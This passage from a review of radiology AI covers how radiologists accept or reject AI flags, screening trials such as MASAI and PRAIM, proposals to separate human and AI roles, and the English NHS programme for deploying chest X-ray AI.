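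Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to the radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. They expect that many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI assistance if training could correct the two mistakes. Their conclusion follows from their data, but their calculation treats one finding at a time. A radiologist who opens a chest X-ray looks at everything on it, so letting software decide about one finding saves her little time.

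### Which radiologists benefit?

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is a second analysis of the same experiment, covering 140 of the radiologists and 15 kinds of finding. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, the change in a radiologist's error ranged from a 1.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. The range was much wider for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, from a 5.6-point fall to an 8.9-point rise.

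Years of experience, specialising in the chest and having used AI before did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Neither did skill. When Yu and her colleagues measured skill and benefit on separate cases, the link between them was too weak to distinguish from chance. Weaker readers seemed to gain much more when both were measured on the same cases, but that comparison is misleading. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays without AI will probably do better on the same X-rays the next time, even if the AI is useless.

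Larger errors in the AI's predictions made the radiologists perform worse overall and on about half of the individual findings.

Experience protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment but didn't help in Yu's study. Yu's team measured the net effect of following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, and a senior radiologist who resists wrong advice may also reject more right advice, as the senior bone-age readers in Taiwan did. How realistically radiologists judge their own accuracy is a more promising predictor. Those with a more realistic idea of it gained more from the AI in a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite.

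### What agreement in a hospital can show

The largest record from ordinary practice comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. Just over half of the 117,063 scans came after the tool arrived. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of flagged cases and found none in 97% of unflagged ones. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports higher agreement at another system, Northwell Health in New York, at about 94% for positive scans and 98% for negative ones.

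None of these figures measures how often radiologists decided correctly. Radiologists rejected 16% of flags, but some of those flags must have been false. A radiologist who agreed with a flag may also have found the clot without the AI's help, particularly in the first hospital system, where the typical radiologist had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the flags in the first year, but only about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right. If the tool kept flagging about one in ten scans, the drop in rejections would add roughly 2 clot diagnoses per 100 scans. The monthly diagnosis rate varied between 7% and 14%, so normal variation could easily hide an increase of that size.

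Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags even after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women rejected 11.6% on average and men 18.0%. Experience had no clear effect on the rejection rate.

The researchers could also see how often each radiologist held the cursor over the preview image that came with a flag.

| Share of flags the radiologist hovered over | Agreement with flags |
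|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The first and last groups have the same agreement rate but probably reached it in different ways. The researchers suggest that radiologists in the first group mostly bypassed the tool, while those in the last examined its flags closely. In the terms used for Urbanside, the first would be unengaged augmentation and the last engaged augmentation. A manager who saw only the agreement rate couldn't tell the groups apart, and nobody can say which group made fewer mistakes without knowing the correct diagnoses.

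Follow-up scans also don't settle whether the radiologist or the tool was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the tool both found no clot in 54% of the new scans. The first diagnosis might have been wrong, or treatment might have worked.

### 101 aneurysm findings that no radiologist accepted or rejected

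In September 2026, Northwell researchers published a study of Aidoc's tool for brain aneurysms on 3,856 CT scans of the head's blood vessels. Radiologists read the scans as usual while the software ran in parallel, without seeing its results, and the researchers compared the two sets of findings afterwards. The headline of Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) wrongly says that AI helped radiologists find more aneurysms.

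*AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the AI alone produced 101 findings, of which 55 were real aneurysms and 46 were false alarms. Radiologists alone found 30 aneurysms. The remaining figures in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Reported by | Real aneurysms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and AI | 110 | 0 |
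| AI only | 55 | 46 |
| Radiologist only | 30 | about 11 |

If radiologists had accepted every true mark, the 55 extra aneurysms would have raised their total of 140 by 39%, the most the tool could have added. The number they would have accepted is unknown. If they had accepted 80% of the true marks and 30% of the false ones, for example, they would have gained 44 aneurysms and 14 false alarms.

Overall, 78% of the AI's findings were right, but only 54% were right among those the radiologist had not reported. Most tools will also be less accurate on such findings, because these exclude the easy cases that both the AI and the radiologist get right. A radiologist who relied on the overall figure would trust the AI too much when its advice could change her report. The ratio of correct findings to false alarms also varied between departments. Among inpatients, the AI alone found 18 aneurysms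 and raised 7 false alarms, whereas among outpatients it found 4 and raised more than 4 false alarms.

The total of 195 aneurysms leaves out any that both the radiologist and the AI missed, so the published sensitivities of 84.6% for the AI and 71.8% for the radiologists are probably too high. The zero in the table suggests that the researchers accepted a finding as real whenever both the radiologist and the AI had reported it.

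### Does it help to read the scan first?

A radiologist who becomes more sceptical of a tool will reject more of its advice, both wrong and right. To follow less wrong advice and also reject less right advice, she needs evidence that distinguishes them, such as an older scan that shows whether a nodule has grown. No study described here measured whether radiologists who check a tool's findings this way make fewer of both errors.

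The usual safeguard against over-reliance on AI is for radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record their reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

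Recording a reading first doesn't seem to eliminate double-counting either. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two mistakes from the readings of 68 radiologists, 35 of whom always gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's.

A better argument for the practice is that averaging two bone-age estimates and using the formula that reached an AUC of 0.88 both require the radiologist's unaided estimate. A hospital could collect the radiologist's and the software's estimates and let a computer combine them. Agarwal and his co-authors warn that radiologists might then change what they report, for instance by exaggerating to outweigh the software.

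Another way to limit the harm from AI advice is to hide the AI's answer when the AI is unsure, which is when it did the most harm in one experiment. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm overall, but that people then missed more cases.

Some new products present the AI's reading first. Aidoc's First Read, which is still investigational, drafts the whole report for the radiologist. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases in which specialists assessed the radiologists' interpretations without knowing which ones had started from a draft. This is a fair way to compare finished reports, but to measure over-reliance, researchers would also have to count the errors in the drafts and how many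 of them the radiologists left in.

### What the experiments leave out

Agarwal's team chose patients with no earlier X-rays. At Urbanside, radiologists often used earlier images to dismiss a mark, so experiments without such images may exaggerate how easily wrong advice misleads people.

Experiments are also too short for radiologists to learn a tool's weaknesses. Radiologists in the UK learned over months where their lung tool tended to fail. The fall in rejected flags in the lung-clot study suggests that behaviour measured in the first weeks may not last.

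Radiologists can't be sued over cases they read in an experiment. Agarwal and his colleagues offered some participants a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and it made no significant difference, but losing a bonus is very different from missing a patient's cancer. At work, a radiologist who overrules a correct flag leaves a record that she dismissed disease the software had detected, which could lead her to accept flags she doubts.

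Patients may also push radiologists to follow the AI when it recommends more testing. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), Madanay and two co-authors asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a lung cancer screening scan. When the AI recommended immediate further tests and the radiologist recommended a repeat scan in six months, participants' average agreement with the radiologist was 4.01 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.57 when the radiologist gave the same advice and there was no AI. There was no such drop when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI.

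## Can AI improve breast screening without radiologists questioning each result?

In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, raised no more false alarms and did little more than half as much reading. The software gave them scores and marks but no reasons. These findings are the strongest challenge to the view that opaque tools fail unless experts question their results. Many readers would draw that view from Urbanside's breast department. The strength of the challenge depends on how the radiologists in the trial used the AI's results, and the published figures show that they rejected a great many.

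### One reader for most women, two for a few

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial. The image archiving system (PACS) randomly assigned each woman's mammograms either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, is an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. The mammography tool Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first looked at the images without the AI's marks, then with them if the score was 8 or more. For the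 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's examinations to read. This makes it unlikely that the better radiologists read mostly one group's examinations.

| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
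| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from the review *Augmentation or erosion?* and the others from Gommers and colleagues. In the interim analysis, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. Lång and colleagues estimated that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour, but they did not measure the time saved.

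Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so they are the closest the trial comes to measuring a benefit to patients. There were 12% fewer in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could lie between 35% fewer and 18% more. The top of that range is just within the limit of 20% more set in the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond 2 centimetres or were otherwise more advanced (38 against 48), but the researchers did not test these differences statistically.

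### Why sensitivity rose more than missed cancers fell

In the trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. For the AI group, that is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. With as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening.

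For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers than those without it, but only 0.2 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they don't need. Chance differences between the two groups may also explain part of the gap.

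In the interim analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, and some in-situ cancers never spread. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the final analysis found no improvement in sensitivity for in-situ cancers (90.7% with AI and 91.8% without). This offers little reassurance about overdiagnosis, because in-situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so those that radiologists miss rarely show up as interval cancers.

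MASAI was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round. If the AI mainly helped radiologists find cancers earlier, they should find fewer in the AI group next time. The drop should be much smaller if many of the extra cancers were harmless and would have stayed undetected.

### How often the Swedish radiologists overruled the AI

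The interim analysis gives the number of cancers found at each level of risk.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | about 14 |
| Highest 1% (also counted in the row above) | 490 | 136 | between 3 and 4 |

The software gave three-quarters of the women a low score and no marks, so the radiologist had almost nothing to question. For the highest scores, it gave her a warning that was right more than a quarter of the time. The older mammography software had placed about 2,000 false marks for every cancer it marked.

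The radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the highest-risk group, although they had been told to recall them by default. If they had also recalled the other 301, and none of those women had a missed cancer, false alarms in the AI group would have risen from 617 to 918. The trial's unchanged specificity therefore depended on radiologists rejecting many of the AI's strongest warnings. Lång and colleagues also stress that radiologists should make the final decision.

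Nobody recorded how the radiologists reached these decisions. They may have zoomed in and compared the images with older ones, as Urbanside's lung radiologists did, or they may have glanced at a mark and recognised a harmless calcification. It's also unknown how many of the 301 decisions were right. Lång's team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original mammograms.

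Lång and colleagues designed the trial to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", although most researchers treat AI's influence on a radiologist's judgment as a danger. A radiologist who knows that only 1 in 5,000 women with a low score has cancer may sensibly want stronger evidence before recalling one of them. She should be readier to recall a woman whose risk is 1 in 14. The score can therefore improve her decisions even if she never asks how the AI produced it.

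The same influence can make radiologists miss cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. They flagged 46% of the examinations with AI support, compared with 59% without it. Specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%. Cancer was far more common in this experiment than in ordinary screening, which the AI was set for, so the AI may have moved the radiologists back towards their usual threshold for flagging an examination.

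In MASAI, AI improved sensitivity on balance, but most of the radiologists were experienced, and they worked at one centre with one make of mammography machine. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much once they believe it is safe. Randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

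Newer software won't necessarily prevent more interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%.

### A warning only after the radiologist has said "normal"

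The German PRAIM study used AI in a way that left more room for a second look. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose whether to use ordinary software or a viewer from Vara, which employs some of the researchers. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist used the Vara viewer.

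The viewer tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal". If the radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the viewer's safety net then showed a warning that outlined the suspicious area. She had to accept or reject the warning.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

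| What happened in the AI-supported group (260,739 women) | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI considered the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it normal and saw the warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Woman was recalled | 541 |
| Woman had cancer | 204 |

The radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings. Fewer than one woman in 100 triggered a warning, and about one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations the AI rated suspicious, 30 seconds for those it left unrated, and 16 seconds for those it tagged as normal. Suspicious images probably take longer to read even without AI, but these times suggest that the radiologists did look again. Eisemann and colleagues therefore describe something close to engaged augmentation.

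The study can't yet show whether the radiologist's second judgment was good. Radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out over two to three years how many of the women involved had cancer. They also write that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the warnings. That may be too strong, since each examination had a second reader who might have spotted some of them.

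The radiologists' freedom to choose their software made the comparison much harder. They could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before opening an examination. Some read the examinations with that tag in the Vara viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the Vara viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The group without AI therefore contained more suspicious examinations, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to have been read with or without AI, based on which pair of radiologists read them and how the AI tagged them.

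Before this adjustment, radiologists had recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, which would have been a clear disadvantage. The adjustment is reasonable, and several other methods gave similar results, but the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on it. MASAI does not need such an adjustment because it assigned women at random.

Overdiagnosis is also a concern in Germany. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was in situ and 0.4 was invasive, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

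### Where do the extra cancers come from?

AI can help a screening programme by highlighting suspicious areas, deciding which examinations need two readers, or prompting radiologists to reconsider examinations they have called normal. The studies combine these uses differently, so comparing the studies gives some idea of what each use contributes.

Using AI to decide how many radiologists read each examination accounts for nearly all the work saved in MASAI, but it can't explain the extra cancers found. Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, which by itself should have lowered detection. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women must have more than made up for the lost reader. MASAI can't separate the effects of these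 three, because the same radiologists received all of them. Lång's team is now running the AI on the other group's mammograms to compare how radiologists read examinations of similar risk with and without AI.

A Korean study, AI-STREAM, comes closer to isolating the effect of the AI's marks and scores. In Korea, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so AI could not change the number of readers. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and that recalls did not change significantly.

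*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a prospective study that gives the clearest evidence for using AI to warn radiologists after they have read the images. Two radiologists read each examination as usual. If both cleared the woman but the AI flagged the images as suspicious, another reader made the final decision. This extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, all of which the first two radiologists had missed, and 83% of them were invasive. However, the method doesn't reduce the amount of reading, and someone still has to judge every warning.

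The people who judge an AI's warning can be too sceptical. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI acted as an independent third reader, whose flags also went to a consensus meeting. Karen Dembrower and her colleagues found that these meetings recalled 14.2% of the examinations flagged by radiologists but only 4.6% of those flagged by AI, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Yet cancer was much more common after an AI flag (22%) than after a radiologist's flag (3.4%).

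If those last two figures are shares of the women recalled, 1,000 AI flags led to 46 recalls and about 10 cancers, while 1,000 radiologists' flags led to 142 recalls and about 5 cancers. The radiologists dismissed more of the AI's flags, even though those flags led to more cancers being found. They may have been biased against the AI, or good at picking out its few convincing flags. Only follow-up of the women they did not recall could show which explanation is right.

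Routine use in Denmark has also given good results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 examinations, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third. These figures support MASAI's but do not show how radiologists treated individual results.

### When no radiologist looks at the mammogram

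In all these studies, at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when no radiologist looks at the low-risk ones. It put the examinations of 31,301 women through two procedures in parallel. One was standard reading by two radiologists. In the other, the AI alone classed low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

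The second procedure reduced the radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, which exceeded the researchers' limit. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, so the programme recalled about seven more women for each extra cancer it found. Detection and recalls rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed stable with three-dimensional ones.

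Radiologists had less work because the AI cleared some examinations on its own. An examination cleared this way can't lead to a recall or a diagnosis, so all the extra cancers and recalls must have come from the examinations that radiologists still read with AI support.

The German study gives an idea of how many cancers radiologists would miss if they stopped reading the examinations AI tagged as normal. In the AI-supported group, they found 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the 154,891 examinations with this tag. They also recalled 1,905 of the women examined, nearly all of them healthy. At an average of 39 seconds per examination, a radiologist would spend more than 80 hours reading these examinations for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read them, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

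That trade may be worse than it looks, because the calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found after seeing the "normal" tag. The tag may have encouraged them to skim and miss cancers that a careful reader would have found. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that in a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional examinations, a similar plan would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

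In ScreenTrustCAD, AI as the only first reader found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 0.98, with a range from 0.93 to 1.04). Radiologists still met to decide whether to recall the women it had flagged.

Software that clears examinations by itself also depends more on its threshold than a tool whose results a radiologist checks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, over an unusually long follow-up of 39 months. But when the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset the threshold because the new images differed too much from the earlier ones. The software update in Scotland made a tool flag far too many women, which staff could notice. A shift in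 the other direction would make the software clear women with cancer, and no radiologist would see their mammograms.

### Should radiologists and AI have separate roles?

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should mostly stop working on the same decision. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their case. Rajpurkar says that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", so some ignore its suggestions and others lean on them too heavily. The editorial proposes three ways to divide the work:

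- In the AI-first model, software does the early part, such as gathering the relevant history from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the images, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- In the case allocation model, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest go to both.

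A hospital could switch between these models. Rajpurkar and Topol imagine a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching trainees.

The screening trials partly support case allocation. MASAI used the AI's score to decide how many radiologists should read an examination, and the Spanish trial let AI read low-risk examinations alone. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their chest X-ray experiment. But radiologists in both trials also saw the AI's results while reading, and the extra cancers came from this assistive arrangement, which Rajpurkar and Topol find disappointing. Topol's doubts rest partly on studies of generative AI, which may have little bearing on software that marks a spot on a mammogram.

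Separate roles would not free radiologists from judging the AI's work either. If the software's summary of a patient's records leaves out an old operation, the radiologist may misread the scar. To catch the omission, she would have to check the summary against the records, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

Another objection concerns responsibility. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that a radiologist must keep final supervision of all AI-supported work, for patients' safety and because of legal liability. It accepts that software may filter out clear-cut cases if every borderline one goes to an expert. But the software determines which cases are clear-cut, so a radiologist could be responsible for an error in an examination she never opened.

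The same review warns that AI can weaken radiologists' skills, especially those of trainees, who lose the chance to search a scan unaided if an alert has already shown them the finding. The doctor-first model would preserve that practice, but case allocation might not, because trainees would see few of the normal examinations that teach them how varied healthy tissue can look.

Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to pilot the models and share the results, and they suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use. A pilot of case allocation in breast screening would need to be very large. As a safeguard, radiologists could reread a random tenth of the examinations that the AI has cleared. At the German rate of one cancer found per 7,700 normal-tagged examinations, they would find about one missed cancer for every 77,000 women cleared. To learn how many more it had missed,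 a programme would have to link its records to a cancer registry and wait several years.

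## What else keeps radiology AI from being bought, installed and used?

Even a tool that does well in trials can take a year or more to reach a hospital's radiologists. The hospital has to choose a product, agree a contract, meet data-protection and safety rules, connect the software to the PACS, train staff and keep paying. This process is unusually well documented in England's National Health Service (NHS), because researchers followed a national programme there from the choice of tools onwards.

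### England's programme for chest AI

In 2023, NHS England launched a £21 million fund to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT to 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks, which chose the tools. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied ten of the networks and looked more closely at three, including two trusts in each. They held 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. Of the two networks not studied, one had joined late and the other was having serious trouble with the project, so the study may understate the difficulties.

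NHS England expected contracts by November 2023 and the first use with patients in December. The three networks that the researchers followed most closely were much later:

| | Contract signed | Trusts began using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | November 2023 | December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

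The first network signed its contract six months before the third, but its trusts started only one to four months before the third network's trusts. Slow contracting therefore explains only part of the delay.

Across the programme, 24 trusts were using AI by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), which features the NHS England official who leads the work, reports that 64 trusts were using it by July 2026 and that AI supported one in three chest X-rays in England. Nearly all the trusts eventually started using AI, but almost two-thirds started at least 11 months late.

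### Choosing a tool and signing for it

Suppliers first had to qualify for a national list by showing that they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity. Each network then received four to nine bids, and a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and others scored them. Quality counted for 40% to 80% of the score and price for 20% to 50%, according to Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*. Sixteen suppliers bid, and the networks in the study chose two.

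Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. They received a lot of technical documentation but little information about how the software would work with the hospitals' own computer systems. A demonstration on those systems might have been more useful. Only a local accuracy test could have shown how well a tool would read the trusts' own X-rays.

Suppliers that lost the bidding then slowed the contracts. Every network received queries from them, and some suppliers alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign for their trusts. Some networks asked one trust to sign first and the others to adopt its contract, while in others each trust completed its own. This added several more weeks.

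### Installing it, one trust at a time

A network could choose one tool for all its trusts but often had to connect it to each trust's systems separately, because the trusts had bought those systems from different companies. The software has to receive the right scans and return each result to the right patient's record. If it also reorders the worklist, it has to pass a priority code to the system that manages the department's examinations and reports. One network had already standardised its trusts' systems, so it could set up the priority codes once for all of them. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common PACS, which delayed this tool but should make the next one easier to install.

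Each trust also ran its own approvals for data protection and patient safety. These were delayed because many trusts would not or could not process forms that didn't follow their own templates, and some approval committees met rarely. Some of this delay was avoidable. At one trust, the safety officer sped up the approval by joining an extended project meeting and going through the possible hazards there.

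Ramsay and colleagues found that dedicated project managers made an important difference. In trusts without one, clinical and IT staff often ran the project on top of their normal work. In the programme's later phase, inexperienced project managers delayed the start at some sites, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers.

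Suppliers usually trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. One site wanted only trained staff to use the tool, but its computer system did not control access for each user, so the site kept a written log. Staff there recognised that a log would be much harder to keep in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. The Royal Surrey County Hospital started with the easier setting, introducing its chest X-ray tool for patients referred by family doctors in September 2024 and in the emergency department the following March, according to the Society of Radiographers' *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*.

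Installation was easier for Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals in and around Chicago, because it built its own software and controlled the systems the software had to fit. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe a model that drafts X-ray reports. The developers connected it to the patient record system and to the program radiologists already used for dictation. A draft was usually ready three seconds after the model started work, and the radiologist opened it by choosing a template. Even so, Northwestern gave the model to a limited group of radiologists first. Few hospitals have the staff to build such a tool.

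### Who pays, and who benefits?

In the Netherlands, money was a more basic obstacle. *Implementation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications in radiology* (Strohm, Hehakaya and colleagues, 2020) draws on 24 interviews held in 2019, 20 of them with staff at seven hospitals. Uncertain funding came up in 14 of the interviews. Departments had little evidence of what the tools added in practice, so they found it hard to justify the cost. The department that pays for a tool may also not be the one that benefits.

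BoneXpert, which estimates bone age from X-rays, was the only AI product in clinical use at several of these hospitals. Radiologists found it easy to use, mainly because it fitted well into the PACS. But at three hospitals, the doctors who had ordered the X-rays did not trust its estimates and repeated every assessment by hand. This extra work must have offset much of the time the radiologists saved.

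*Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* reports that the share of Dutch centres using AI still rose, from one in five in 2020 to at least one in three in 2022. Several centres dropped some of their products, and money and IT remained the main obstacles.

England's national fund removed much of the financial obstacle, although no one had shown that AI had a large benefit. The later evaluation found that overall costs were slightly lower with AI than before it, but the gain in patients' health was negligible, according to the Nuffield Trust interview. Setup costs were modest for a radiology department, although the cost records were incomplete.

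A randomised trial in five NHS trusts was also discouraging. Moving abnormal chest X-rays up the queue sped up reports but not lung cancer diagnoses, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital group that led the trial. The trial did not change the rest of the patients' care, so they may have spent the time saved waiting for a CT. In June 2026, less than three months after this result, the government promised £20 million to put chest X-ray AI into every English trust by 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UK deepens AI adoption in healthcare with new NHS funding*. Weak evidence had made Dutch departments hesitate, but it did not stop the English expansion. The older mammography software had likewise spread through American hospitals once Medicare paid more for it.

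Trusts still have work to do after the launch. Ramsay and colleagues expected staff to adjust the threshold for abnormal results early on to limit the number of extra CT scans. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. Many trusts also struggled to measure what the software achieved, because they had to link radiology records to data held elsewhere. NHS England required figures from before the launch before it would release the money, but a trust's ability to monitor the results apparently did not affect who got funding.

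### What it costs to open a result

When a hospital has several AI tools, the radiologist may have to assemble their results herself. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT on which one tool writes its finding into the PACS, a second posts a risk score in its own worklist and a third needs a separate login. Each defines "urgent" differently, and the results arrive at different points in the reading. The article relies on Lior Eshel, who has a commercial reason to stress the problem because his company, TestDynamics, sells a platform for combining such tools. But the UK consultants and American teleradiologists mentioned earlier, who had nothing to sell, made similar complaints about separate programs and late results.

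The effort of opening results matters because most of them change nothing:

time spent per useful result = time to open and check one result ÷ share of results that change the report

Suppose one result in 30 changes the report. If the radiologist can see each result in the PACS and check it in 10 seconds, she spends 5 minutes checking results for each one that changes the report. If a separate login raises the time to 40 seconds per result, she spends 20 minutes. A result that arrives after she has finished the scan takes even longer to check, because she has to reopen the scan and find her place again.

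Convenience alone isn't enough, though. Urbanside's breast radiologists needed only one click to see the AI's marks, but the marks were so rarely useful that finding a helpful one still took a lot of effort.

Additional tools also add false alarms. Suppose five tools read the same scan and each wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If their errors are independent, about 23% of healthy patients (1 − 0.95⁵) will have at least one false flag. Eshel says that when a hospital adds tools, "the second is where workflows break", because it brings another stream of alerts and a smaller gain than the first.

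The English programme required staff to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's. This protects their independence, but checking the AI's result is an extra step, so the tool can hardly make an individual X-ray quicker to read. Any time saved has to come from elsewhere, such as doing the work in a better order.

### Does AI save reading time?

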